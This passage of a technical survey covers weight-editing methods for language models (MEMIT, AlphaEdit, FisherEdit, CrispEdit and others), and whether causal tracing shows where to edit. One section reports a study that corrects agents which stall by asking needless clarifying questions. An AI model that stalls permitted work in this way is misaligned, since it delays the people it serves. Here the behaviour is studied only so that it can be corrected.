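where k_f and v_f are the keys and target values for formulas, and k_d and v_d are those for descriptions. The other update solves the same kind of problem for the instance alone and goes into the middle layers.

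Two of the scores are specific to rules. Instance portability measures how often the edited model applies the new rule correctly to numbers, such as 12 and 13 after an edit that used 16 and 9. Rule understanding measures whether the new rule holds consistently across formula, description and instance. Wang and colleagues compared DMLE with ROME, MEMIT, a method called GRACE that leaves the weights alone, and a baseline that simply states the new rule in the prompt. These are the main results:

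| Model | Method | Efficacy | Locality | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | MEMIT | 88.9% | 44.8% | 23.1% | 11.3% |
| | Rule in the prompt | 67.0% | – | 30.9% | 18.9% |
| | DMLE | 95.0% | 46.8% | 59.2% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 97.2% | 48.3% | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| | Rule in the prompt | 92.6% | – | 52.8% | 27.2% |
| | DMLE | 96.5% | 51.0% | 63.5% | 85.5% |
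| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 97.8% | 46.3% | 39.9% | 19.6% |
| | Rule in the prompt | 93.2% | – | 50.6% | 29.1% |
| | DMLE | 98.2% | 52.1% | 64.6% | 87.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | MEMIT | 53.5% | 23.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| | Rule in the prompt | 95.2% | – | 38.6% | 28.0% |
| | DMLE | 54.2% | 34.4% | 41.2% | 45.9% |

On average, DMLE scores 13.91 percentage points higher than the strongest baseline on instance portability and 50.19 points higher on rule understanding. The prompt is the strongest baseline on both measures for every model. The gain in instance portability is 28.3 points on GPT-J but only 2.6 on LLaMA-3-8B. On LLaMA, DMLE also fails to produce the new answer on almost half of the edited prompts themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that this weakness comes from MEMIT, which does equally badly on that model.

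DMLE has the highest locality of the three methods that change weights. ROME's scores are 17.3%, 48.1%, 50.1% and 27.2%, in the order of the table. But DMLE's best score is only 52.1%, so it still damages much of what it should preserve. After the edit to the geometric mean, GPT-J correctly applied the false formula to 12 and 13 and still answered correctly about the area of a circle. But when asked for the formula for the arithmetic mean, it began to describe the geometric mean.

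High scores on one form of a rule don't guarantee high scores on the others either. After the refraction edit, GPT-J correctly calculated 0.2 from the false law, given n₁ = 1.5, sin θ₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 1.2. But when asked for the law itself in a reworded question, it gave an unrelated formula.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

DMLE assumes that the layers with the largest tracing effects are the best ones to edit. Meng and colleagues had supported this by applying ROME at different layers of GPT-2 XL. Edits generalised best in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. But this comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match also holds for individual facts. If it does, each fact should be easiest to edit in the layer where tracing places it, such as layer 5 for one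 fact and layer 17 for another.

They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, restoring five layers at a time, and edited each fact at nine different layers. Many facts had their peak outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits in that range worked. Their score for an edit is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

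At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between edit success and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Much of the 94.7% is presumably the difference between the last layer and the rest. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left far more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

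Their explanation is that each layer adds its contribution to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what several others have added. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing finds where information is present as the model computes its answer, not where changing the weights would work best. They accept that tracing has been useful in other ways, such as showing that the subject's last token is important.

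Later results mostly suggest that the choice of layer matters more than the location of each fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts have the same best editing layer, whatever they are about. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. The correlation was lower in Dream because edits still worked beyond the layers that tracing had highlighted.

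The choice of layer can also have little effect on standard scores. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares edits to the last three layers of Gemma3 with edits to the layers that tracing selects. Efficacy was 94.8% for the last three layers and 95.2% for the traced layers, and locality was 96.4% and 96.8%, respectively. On stricter tests, the traced layers did about four points better on generality but two points worse on locality.

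The results of Hase and colleagues mean that a successful edit is weak evidence that tracing found the right place. These results don't refute Wang and colleagues, who choose layers from the average profile of a whole form, as Meng and colleagues did for facts, rather than separately for each rule. Hase and colleagues also warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently from the simple facts they tested, and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) likewise treats this as an open question.

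### Better layers or more training material?

DMLE has another advantage over the other methods in the comparison, because it learns all three forms of a rule (formula, description and instance). Wang and colleagues gave the other methods one form at a time and averaged the scores. A model that has learned only the new formula is likely to fail a test of consistency across all three, whichever layers the editor changed.

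Their ablation removes parts of the method one by one, which helps separate the two effects. The next table adds MEMIT's scores from the main experiment for comparison. "Default layers" means a single block of adjacent layers of the kind used for editing facts.

| Forms in the edit | Layers and updates | Qwen2-7B: rule understanding | Qwen2-7B: instance portability | LLaMA-3-8B: rule understanding | LLaMA-3-8B: instance portability |
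|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (MEMIT) | Default layers | 19.6% | 39.9% | 12.4% | 26.6% |
| All three | Default layers, separate updates | 82.5% | 50.6% | 42.3% | 35.5% |
| All three | Default layers, one joint update | 84.3% | 51.4% | 43.0% | 37.3% |
| All three | Traced layers, separate updates | 84.9% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 40.4% |
| All three (DMLE) | Traced layers, formula and description share an update | 87.6% | 64.6% | 45.9% | 41.2% |

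Most of the gain in rule understanding comes from training on all three forms. On Qwen2-7B, DMLE scores 68 points higher than MEMIT, and including all three forms in the edit accounts for 63 of those points without any change to the layers. The headline gain of 50.19 points is therefore poor evidence for localisation.

Instance portability supports it better. With separate updates in both cases, moving from the default layers to the traced ones adds 13.3 points on Qwen2-7B and 4.9 on LLaMA-3-8B. But this gain may have a different cause from the one Wang and colleagues propose. Their arrangement puts the instance update in different matrices from the other updates, so it and the others can no longer overwrite each other. Any two separate groups of layers might have this benefit.

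The most direct test would be to swap the groups, putting the instance update in the early layers and the update for formulas and descriptions in the middle, while keeping the number of layers the same. If instance portability stayed near 64% on Qwen2-7B, the benefit would come from separation, and if it fell back towards 51%, the location would matter. Wang and colleagues didn't run this test. Trying the instance update in several other bands would also help. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows that such a sweep is practical by testing MEMIT in eight candidate bands of Gemma-2-2B, using the same 1,000 facts each time. Any such test should measure locality, which the ablation omits, because changing the layers might improve the edited rule while harming its neighbours.

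### Tracing the new answer as well as the old one

*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to be cautious about tracing. Tracing shows how a model recalls its old answer, but the purpose of editing is to make the model produce a new one. The paper proposes a probe that compares the two answers at every layer.

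The probe applies the model's final output step to the hidden state at an earlier layer, as if the calculation ended there. This gives a probability for every token. The experimenter then counts how many tokens have a higher probability than the first token of each answer, so a rank of 0 means that the answer is in first place. Using 10,000 prompts on LLaMA-7B, Shi and colleagues found three stages:

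- In the low layers, at the subject's last token, the old answer moves up the ranking while the new one hardly moves.
- In the middle layers, at the position where the model makes its prediction, both answers move up sharply. Shi and colleagues infer that attention is collecting every answer that fits the relation.
- At the start of the high layers, the old answer gains probability and the new one drops back.

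They therefore edit the low and high layers, where the model treats the two answers differently, and leave the middle alone. Their method, JEEP, calculates both changes together so that they support each other. With 10,000 false facts in LLaMA-7B, the results were:

| Layers edited | Efficacy | Generality (rewordings) | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low only | 98.4% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| High only | 89.8% | 56.6% | 60.7% |
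| Both, calculated separately | 98.2% | 83.3% | 72.5% |
| Both, calculated together (JEEP) | 99.8% | 85.4% | 75.7% |

Editing both regions adds nearly five points of generality and slightly reduces locality. Locality falls further when the two changes are calculated separately, so choosing good regions isn't enough if the edits to them conflict. Shi and colleagues didn't compare JEEP with an edit to the low and middle layers, which leaves the same gap as in the rule experiment. The method also needs adapting for rules, because the probe follows the first token of an answer, and a false formula may begin with the same token as the true one, as √(a+b) and √(a×b) do.

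### Edits confined to a band of layers in agents

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026) tested localised edits on a rule of behaviour. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks, may ask which draft to send to Sam when there is only one. The correction should stop such questions but keep those about ambiguous requests. As with the aneurysm correction, the editor has to change one response while protecting another that is right under slightly different conditions.

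Zavattari and colleagues screened 13 model families and found five suitable, because these sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted directly. In each of the five, they found a direction in the hidden state that separates "about to ask" from "about to act". Shifting the state along this direction at the best layer, well beyond its usual value for acting, turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions. Shifting it only to the usual value worked in 12% to 20% of cases in four families and 75% in the fifth. Shifts along random directions at the same layers had no effect. The best layer was between 55% and 81% of the way through the network.

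They then trained each model on the corrections using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing ones. One version added them only in a band of layers chosen from the localisation results, and the other added them in every layer. To pass, an edit had to at least halve the number of times an overseer needed to intervene, lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and meet two other criteria.

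| Model | Overlap with style (cosine) | Band only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.12 | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Failed all 3, losing 11–14 legitimate questions |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | Failed its only run, never asking again | Passed its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.07 | Failed all 3, losing 12–15 legitimate questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.42 | Failed all 3, losing 51–92 legitimate questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
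| Phi-4 | 0.21–0.52 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

The second column shows the overlap between the direction for asking or acting and a "style" direction, which is the difference between the model's states when told always to ask and when told never to ask. After testing Qwen and Gemma, Zavattari and colleagues predicted that a band edit would work when this overlap was low. OLMo-3 had the lowest overlap, but its band edit failed. They then proposed that the band also had to be late in the network. The original and revised criteria gave opposite predictions for Phi-4, and the first Phi-4 run contradicted both. They had decided in advance when to stop, and didn't propose a third criterion.

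The experiment supports the view that finding where a model makes a decision isn't enough to determine where to edit that decision. It can't fully explain the success on Qwen, because it compares one band of layers only with the full set. An equally wide band elsewhere might have worked too, if the benefit came from having fewer trainable weights.

The width of the band had a clearer effect. Gemma did not learn the corrections with a band of three layers. With 8 to 12 layers, it learned them but stopped asking questions altogether. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to stop asking only the needless ones, whereas Qwen did this with 8 of its 36. An edit can therefore have enough capacity to change a response but too little to learn when the change should apply. Correcting the aneurysm error with too narrow an edit might also remove modus tollens.

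## Changing the weights under a constraint that protects other rules

After choosing which matrices to change, an editor still has to decide how far the change may disturb everything else stored in them. The rank-one edit stores the new value exactly and accepts whatever disturbance is left over. Later methods treat both as costs and look for the change Δ with the lowest total:

total cost = error on the new items + penalty for disturbing the old ones

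Let K₁ be the matrix whose columns are the keys of the edited items, V₁ the matrix of their target values, and R = V₁ − WK₁ the changes those values need. If an edit adds Δ to the weights W, the error on the new items is ‖ΔK₁ − R‖². The methods differ mainly in the penalty. MEMIT penalises changes in the values of a sample of old keys, while *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) forbids them. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises changes to individual weights, with a larger penalty for weights to which the model's output is more sensitive.

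### Penalising change on old keys

If K₀ holds the sampled old keys, MEMIT, the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), looks for the Δ that minimises

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

where λ sets how much a disturbance to the old values costs. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which means that (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + λΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0. Writing C for K₀K₀ᵀ and collecting the terms in Δ gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

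R contains the changes in value, and K₁ᵀ compares an incoming key with the edited ones. The inverse reduces the edit's effect in directions where the old keys have large components.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT lets the edit fall short if reaching the target would disturb too much. For a single edit the difference is easy to see. With h = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁, MEMIT's formula reduces to

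Δ = r (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (λ + h)

This is the rank-one edit with λ added to the denominator, so for a single edit, raising λ shrinks the edit and the damage to other rules in the same proportion.

Take the three keys from the earlier example, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). If we edit the first item and put the other two in the protected sample, h is 4.56, and the items move by these shares of the intended change:

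| λ | Edited item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.36 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.30 | −0.24 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

The second item always moves 37% as far as the edited item actually moves. Only a different sample could change that ratio. When several items share an edit, λ also affects the balance between them.

In practice λ is large. Shi and colleagues ran MEMIT with a λ of 15,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for LLaMA, using statistics from 100,000 text samples. If C is an average over the sample, a λ of 15,000 gives the old keys as much weight as 15,000 typical keys.

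### Forbidding change on old keys

AlphaEdit replaces the penalty on old keys with a strict condition, ΔK₀ = 0. Each row of Δ must then lie in the null space, the set of directions at right angles to every sampled key. Fang and colleagues find this space by computing the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how far the sampled keys extend along it. The eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero become the columns of a matrix U₀, which gives the projector P = U₀U₀ᵀ. Multiplying any change by P removes the part that would alter an old value.

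The method then minimises

‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, so the middle term discourages the new edit from undoing them. The last term penalises large changes of any kind, and Fang and colleagues give it a weight of 1. Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that projecting twice is the same as projecting once, gives the change to add to W:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹

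Here I is the identity matrix. For a single edit with no earlier ones, this reduces to r(Pk₁)ᵀ / (λ + k₁ᵀPk₁).

In the example, protecting only the third key, (0, 1), leaves the direction (1, 0) free. The edited key lies entirely in that direction, so with a very small λ the edit reaches its target and the third item doesn't move. But the second item moves by 0.6 of the change, as it would with no protection. Protecting only the second key leaves the direction (0.8, −0.6) free, and the third item moves by −0.75 of the change. The second and third keys together span the whole plane, so protecting both leaves no direction for the edit. P is then zero and nothing changes, including the item we wanted to correct.

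The same thing could easily happen in a language model. Fang and colleagues sample 100,000 keys, and Llama 3 8B's keys have only 14,336 numbers, so the sample could use every direction at least slightly. They note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and therefore keep every direction whose eigenvalue is below a threshold τ of 0.01. This makes editing possible but weakens the guarantee. The old values can now move, by a squared distance of up to

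τ‖ΔP‖²

This is a total over the sample, or an average if K₀K₀ᵀ is itself an average. The protection therefore depends on the size of the edit as well as the projection, so a large enough edit can do harm even in directions that the old keys hardly use.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Efficacy was 98.9%, against 65.7% for MEMIT. Locality fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same result, with a locality of 69.0%. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, locality fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. AlphaEdit is clearly better than MEMIT here, but a loss of more than 20 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that preserved knowledge stays unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan point out that the guarantee covers only a fixed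 sample of keys. The method does not ensure that this sample includes the neighbouring facts that CounterFact tests.

### What protects knowledge in AlphaEdit

Yang and colleagues found that, at the default threshold, the projector P is nearly the identity matrix. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen directions exceed the threshold, well under 1% of the total, so P leaves most edits almost unchanged. They then compared results with and without P at the same λ. Efficacy, generality and locality were almost the same across most of the range of λ.

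Changing λ had a much larger effect. At 10⁻⁵, all three scores collapsed and the size of the edits grew by many orders of magnitude from batch to batch. At 10⁻⁴, the size still spiked occasionally, and from 10⁻³ upwards it stayed bounded. This fits the bound above, since a projection that lets through a small fraction of the disturbance can't help much if the edit grows a thousandfold.

The penalty on size, λ, has to be large enough to keep the edits stable, but beyond that point its exact value makes little difference in these tests. As λ ranged from 10⁻³ to 1, the average of the three scores varied by only 0.8 points on Llama, 1.6 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.4 on Olmo-3-7B.

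Yang and colleagues tested whether the default projector was too weak by lowering τ, which protects more directions. Locality improved, but efficacy and generality dropped sharply. Storing the new item requires some of the same directions that old keys use, as in the example, where protecting both neighbours made the edit impossible.

Fang and colleagues, however, found that adding the projection to MEMIT and two other methods raised editing scores by 28% on average. Both results could be right. The projector removes the few dozen directions that the sampled keys use most, which may matter a good deal in a method that doesn't separately limit the size of its edits. AlphaEdit has such a limit, so the projection may be mostly redundant there.

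### Penalising change to sensitive weights

A penalty on the size of Δ treats all weights alike, although changing some of them affects the model's output far more than changing others. FisherEdit estimates this sensitivity before editing. For the weight in row i and column j, it takes the gradient of the loss on each of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and averages the squares:

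Fᵢⱼ = average of (∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ)²

These numbers approximate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a small change to the weights, ½ΣFᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ² is roughly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the change. Using only the diagonal leaves out how changes to two weights can reinforce or cancel each other.

FisherEdit minimises

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + λΣFᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²

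Because every weight has its own price, no single inverse works for the whole matrix, but each row has its own solution. Let δᵢ, ρᵢ and fᵢ be row i of Δ, R and F, let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix with fᵢ along its diagonal, and let G = K₁K₁ᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ. Setting the derivative to zero gives δᵢ(G + λDᵢ) = ρᵢK₁ᵀ, and so

δᵢ = ρᵢK₁ᵀ (G + λDᵢ)⁻¹

If all the Fᵢⱼ were equal to 1, this would be AlphaEdit without the projector.

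Suppose we edit the second item in the example, whose key is (0.6, 0.8), and the weights in the first column are four times as sensitive as those in the second. With a small λ, the first item moves 0.21 times as far as the edited one, and the third moves 1.10 times as far. With equal sensitivities, they would move 0.60 and 0.80 times as far. The edit mostly changes the less sensitive weights, so the third item, which relies on them, moves more. If we edit the first item instead, its key (1, 0) uses only one weight in each row. The penalty can then shrink the change in sensitive rows, but within each row the second item still moves 0.6 times as far as the edited one. So the Fisher penalty can't protect a particular neighbour the way a penalty on its key can.

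Yang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after nearly 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Method | Efficacy | Generality (rewordings) | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 65.0% | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| ROME | 33.8% | 36.5% | 68.2% |
| MEMIT | 48.0% | 47.6% | 52.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |

ROME's locality does not show that it protects other rules well, because a model that has mostly failed to learn the new answers will still rank the old ones higher.

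FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit is small. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random orders of the edits, the difference in locality almost vanished (73.9% against 73.8%), while FisherEdit led on generality, 92.7% to 90.2%. The sensitivities seem to matter within FisherEdit. Replacing them all with 1 reduced locality from 75.7% to 72.2%, and flattening just the highest 1% accounted for about half of that loss.

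This last test also qualifies the earlier conclusion about AlphaEdit's projector. With every sensitivity set to 1 and λ at 10⁻³, FisherEdit has the same objective as AlphaEdit without the projector, and it scored 72.2% on locality. AlphaEdit with the projector and the same λ scored 75.0%. Unless the two sets of runs differed in some other way, the projector adds nearly three points of locality. This is small compared with the collapse at a very low λ, but about as much as the Fisher weighting adds.

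Both methods do much worse on Cohen and colleagues' questions, some of which concern other facts about the edited subject. On Olmo-3-7B, locality on these questions was 33.4% for AlphaEdit and 42.3% for FisherEdit. Facts about the same subject have nearly identical keys, as in the earlier Apple example, so neither method can easily change one without affecting the others.

### Restricting edits to low-curvature directions

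Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, start from a more direct statement of the aim. They reduce the loss on the edit while keeping the model's behaviour on a reference set almost unchanged. If u is the list of all the weight changes, and the original weights already minimise the reference loss, that loss has no slope and rises by about

½uᵀHu

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions of high curvature, in which the loss rises steeply. Along those with eigenvalues near zero, the model can move a long way with little effect.

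Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so the loss still has a slope. Ikram and colleagues therefore replace the difference in loss with a Bregman divergence, which leaves out that slope. For a language model's usual loss, the Bregman divergence is the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities. The curvature of the Bregman divergence is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which for this loss is the Fisher information matrix.

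CrispEdit and FisherEdit therefore approximate the same matrix, and both build on elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a 2017 method for training a network on a new task while preserving its performance on an old one. EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and adds the resulting penalty to the loss at every training step. FisherEdit uses the same kind of penalty but solves for the edit directly. CrispEdit keeps more of the matrix and replaces the penalty with a hard constraint. It ranks directions by curvature, removes the highest-curvature ones until they account for a chosen fraction γ of the total curvature, and fine-tunes the model only in the remaining directions.

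The full curvature matrix is far too large to store, so CrispEdit approximates it with K-FAC, which needs only two small matrices for each weight matrix. One records which directions the keys lie along, and the other records which output directions affect the loss. The curvature of a change is the product of an eigenvalue from each, so a change risks disturbing other rules only if old keys lie along its input direction and later layers are sensitive to its output direction.

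AlphaEdit uses only the keys. Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, any change that leaves all the reference keys' values fixed also has zero curvature, but a change with zero curvature may still alter those values. In the example, protecting the second and third keys left AlphaEdit with no possible edit. Suppose each value has two numbers and the second doesn't affect the answers for the protected items. CrispEdit could then change the second number freely, but this would help only if the edited item's answer depends on it.

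Ikram and colleagues first compared the criteria on a small image classifier, for which they could calculate the exact Hessian. They trained it on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, allowing only changes in low-curvature directions. The exact Hessian gave the best balance between the two tasks, and the Gauss–Newton version and K-FAC did nearly as well. Restricting changes using only the keys' directions did worse.

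They then made 3,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. For efficacy in the next table, the model had to write an acceptable answer itself, as judged by another language model, which is harder than preferring the new answer to the old one. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Method | Efficacy, question-and-answer prompt | Efficacy, bare question | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.2% | 0.3% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
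| Fine-tuning | 12.3% | 1.6% | 67.4% | 18.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 50.5% | 47.4% | 37.5% |
| CrispEdit | 79.4% | 38.4% | 69.3% | 76.5% |

CrispEdit preserves the model's general abilities far better than AlphaEdit, and it took about three minutes instead of six hours. It does worse than AlphaEdit on the bare questions, and that gap was much larger on another dataset, WikiBigEdit (28.4% against 73.9%). These results don't measure the effect on neighbouring facts. A model can keep its score on school mathematics while losing modus tollens, so the results are weak evidence that CrispEdit protects the rules closest to an edit.

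The projection matters in CrispEdit. When Ikram and colleagues removed it, leaving ordinary fine-tuning, the model's general abilities deteriorated badly. Unlike AlphaEdit, CrispEdit has no explicit penalty on the size of the edit that could limit the damage without the projection.

### Edits in crowded directions

All these methods have trouble when the edited keys share directions with many other keys. Two papers from November 2026 examine such cases, one with translated facts and the other with different kinds of task.

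Verma and colleagues had found that an English edit has little effect on the matching keys in Hindi and Urdu. Editing many facts together makes this worse. In a batch, a Hindi key receives some of the change meant for its own fact and some of the changes meant for all the others. With MEMIT's formula, the shares from all the facts are the entries of the matrix

K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹ K₂

where K₁ holds the English keys and K₂ the translated ones. The diagonal entries are the wanted shares, and the rest is interference. Verma and colleagues divided the overall size of the unwanted entries by that of the wanted ones. The ratio was 4 to 5 for German and 8 to 20 for Hindi and Urdu. AlphaEdit additionally removes the part of each translated key that lies in protected directions, but this can't create a match that was missing to begin with.

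Retraining the model to bring the languages' internal states closer together made the keys match much better, but the edits transferred only somewhat better, and the model lost some performance on other tasks. If aneurysms and pumps also produce very different keys, a batch edit built from medical examples could affect the pump case mainly through interference from other edits.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, study what happens when an editor has to protect several domains at once. A change that preserves two domains must lie in both of their null spaces, and the overlap can be much smaller than either. Their Conflict Index measures the loss:

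1 − (dimension of the shared null space) / (dimension of the smaller null space)

In the three-key example, protecting the second key leaves one free direction and protecting the third leaves a different one. Because they have no free direction in common, the index is 1, its highest possible value. The index also depends on sample size. With 50 keys from each domain and 14,336 dimensions, the exact index cannot exceed about 0.0035, however different the domains are. It is therefore more useful for ranking pairs of domains than as an absolute measure. Liang and colleagues found that the ranking changed little with small samples.

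The paper that introduced Mu-Edit compares it with AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, editing the model in five domains in turn: general facts, Chinese-language knowledge, safety, question answering and the sentiment of film reviews. After all five, AlphaEdit's generality on the general facts was only 24%. Reordering the domains to keep conflicting ones apart raised it to 51%. Mu-Edit reached 80% in the original order, with locality of 57%, and 85% in the best order, with locality of 63%.

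Most of Mu-Edit's advantage therefore doesn't come from the ordering. Part of it may come from protecting less. Mu-Edit protects only the two preceding domains in its sequence, and when two domains conflict strongly, it also drops the least-used directions from one domain's protected set. In a separate test on single domains, dropping 15% to 30% of the directions made little difference, and performance suffered more clearly beyond 45%. By contrast, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* found that mixing facts with different relations in one batch did no particular harm. The conflict seems to arise between kinds of task that use the network differently, and someone editing rules is more likely to face that situation.

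### Choosing the sample, the threshold and the strength

The choice of protected sample matters most when editing a rule. For the aneurysm correction, the sample should include many cases of modus tollens, as well as scans that show neither bleeding nor swelling. It should leave out other cases of the faulty inference, since protecting those would preserve the error. If the sampled values hardly change but the network's answers to modus tollens questions outside the sample do, the sample has too few of the related cases that need protection. If the network answers the edited prompt correctly but still gives the old answer to the pump case, the sample may contain cases of the faulty inference.

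Adding more text of the same kind probably helps less. CrispEdit kept most of the model's general abilities with only 100 examples. FisherEdit lost about one point of locality with 50 questions instead of 1,000. Mu-Edit was more sensitive, and its locality on general facts fell from 63% to 54% when Liang and colleagues reduced the sample from 10,000 examples per domain to 50. They also replaced three quarters of the question-answering sample with mathematics problems and saw almost no change in the other four domains, but they did not measure the effect on question answering itself.

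For the threshold, an editor can calculate how much of the edited key survives the projection:

‖Pk₁‖² / ‖k₁‖²

In the example, this value is 1 when we protect the third key, 0.64 when we protect the second and 0 when we protect both. A value near 0 means the threshold protects too many directions. The edit then either fails or has to become very large to reach its target, which puts everything outside the sample at risk. If the value is near 1 for every edit, and switching the projection off changes none of the scores, the threshold is too loose to have any effect. Stricter protection means a lower τ in AlphaEdit but a higher γ in CrispEdit.

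The strength λ can't be copied from one method to another, because it multiplies a different quantity in each. Normal settings include 15,000 in MEMIT, 1 in AlphaEdit and 0.001 in FisherEdit. If λ is too low, the edits grow from one batch to the next. An editor who records ‖Δ‖ can detect this growth before the model gets any test question wrong. If λ is too high, the edited values stop well short of their targets, so efficacy is poor even though locality looks excellent.

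## Separating rules that share circuits before editing them

A constraint on an edit can do little to protect a neighbouring rule that uses nearly the same directions as the edited one. Lei and colleagues, who supplied the aneurysm example, propose changing the network before the edit so that different rules share less of it. They call the task reasoning editing and their method REdit.

### Finding the circuit for an inference pattern

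Their questions come from ContextHub, a benchmark of propositional logic. One of its easiest patterns is "A or B implies C; C is false; is B true?", and the right answer is FALSE. ContextHub fills in the letters with content from 11 subject areas or with meaningless strings. In one version, uplift or erosion produces tall, steep mountains, an area has none, and the question is whether erosion shaped the land. Each pattern has 60 versions, so the three difficulty levels that Lei and colleagues used, with 360, 600 and 2,880 questions, contain 6, 10 and 48 patterns.

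They look for each pattern's circuit, the set of connections in the model that carries out the inference. A connection, or edge, passes the output of one attention head or feed-forward block to a later one. Testing every edge separately would take too many runs, so they use edge attribution patching, which estimates every edge's effect at once.

The method compares two prompts with the same premises. The clean prompt asks for the conclusion, and the corrupted prompt asks only for recall of a premise. Let s be the log-probability of the right answer to the clean prompt, and let v be the signal that an edge carries. The estimated effect of giving that edge its corrupted signal is

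∇s · (v corrupted − v clean)

where ∇s is the rate at which s changes with the signal. If an edge carries a single number, s rises by 2 per unit of it, and corruption lowers it by 0.1, the estimated effect is −0.2. This is a first-order estimate, so it can be wrong when the signal changes a lot. Lei and colleagues average the effect over ten versions of the pattern, reverse the sign so that useful edges score high, and keep the top 5% of edges as the circuit.

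They then measure the distance between two circuits in three ways. Suppose one circuit has edges a (weight 3) and b (weight 1), and the other has edges a (weight 2) and c (weight 2).

- The weighted Jaccard distance takes the smaller weight for each edge and divides their sum by the sum of the larger weights, then subtracts the result from 1. Here it is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.
- The edit distance adds up the differences in weight and divides by the same sum of larger weights. Here it is 4/6, also 0.67.
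- The optimal transport distance converts the weights into shares and finds the cheapest way to turn one circuit into the other. Half of the weight has to move to edge c, which costs little if c connects similar parts of the network to a and b.

The first two distances always agree, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, because the difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. The evidence therefore comes from at most two independent distances.

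### The Circuit-Interference Law

To measure interference, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on a few examples of pattern i and tested it on pattern j. They define the interference as

|accuracy on j after the edit − accuracy on j before it|

and fit a straight line, interference ≈ α + β × distance. The slope β was negative for every distance measure, as was the correlation, and this held across different numbers of edits, random seeds and subsets of the data. Patterns with closer circuits tended to affect each other more. They call this the Circuit-Interference Law, and state that interference is proportional to the overlap between circuits.

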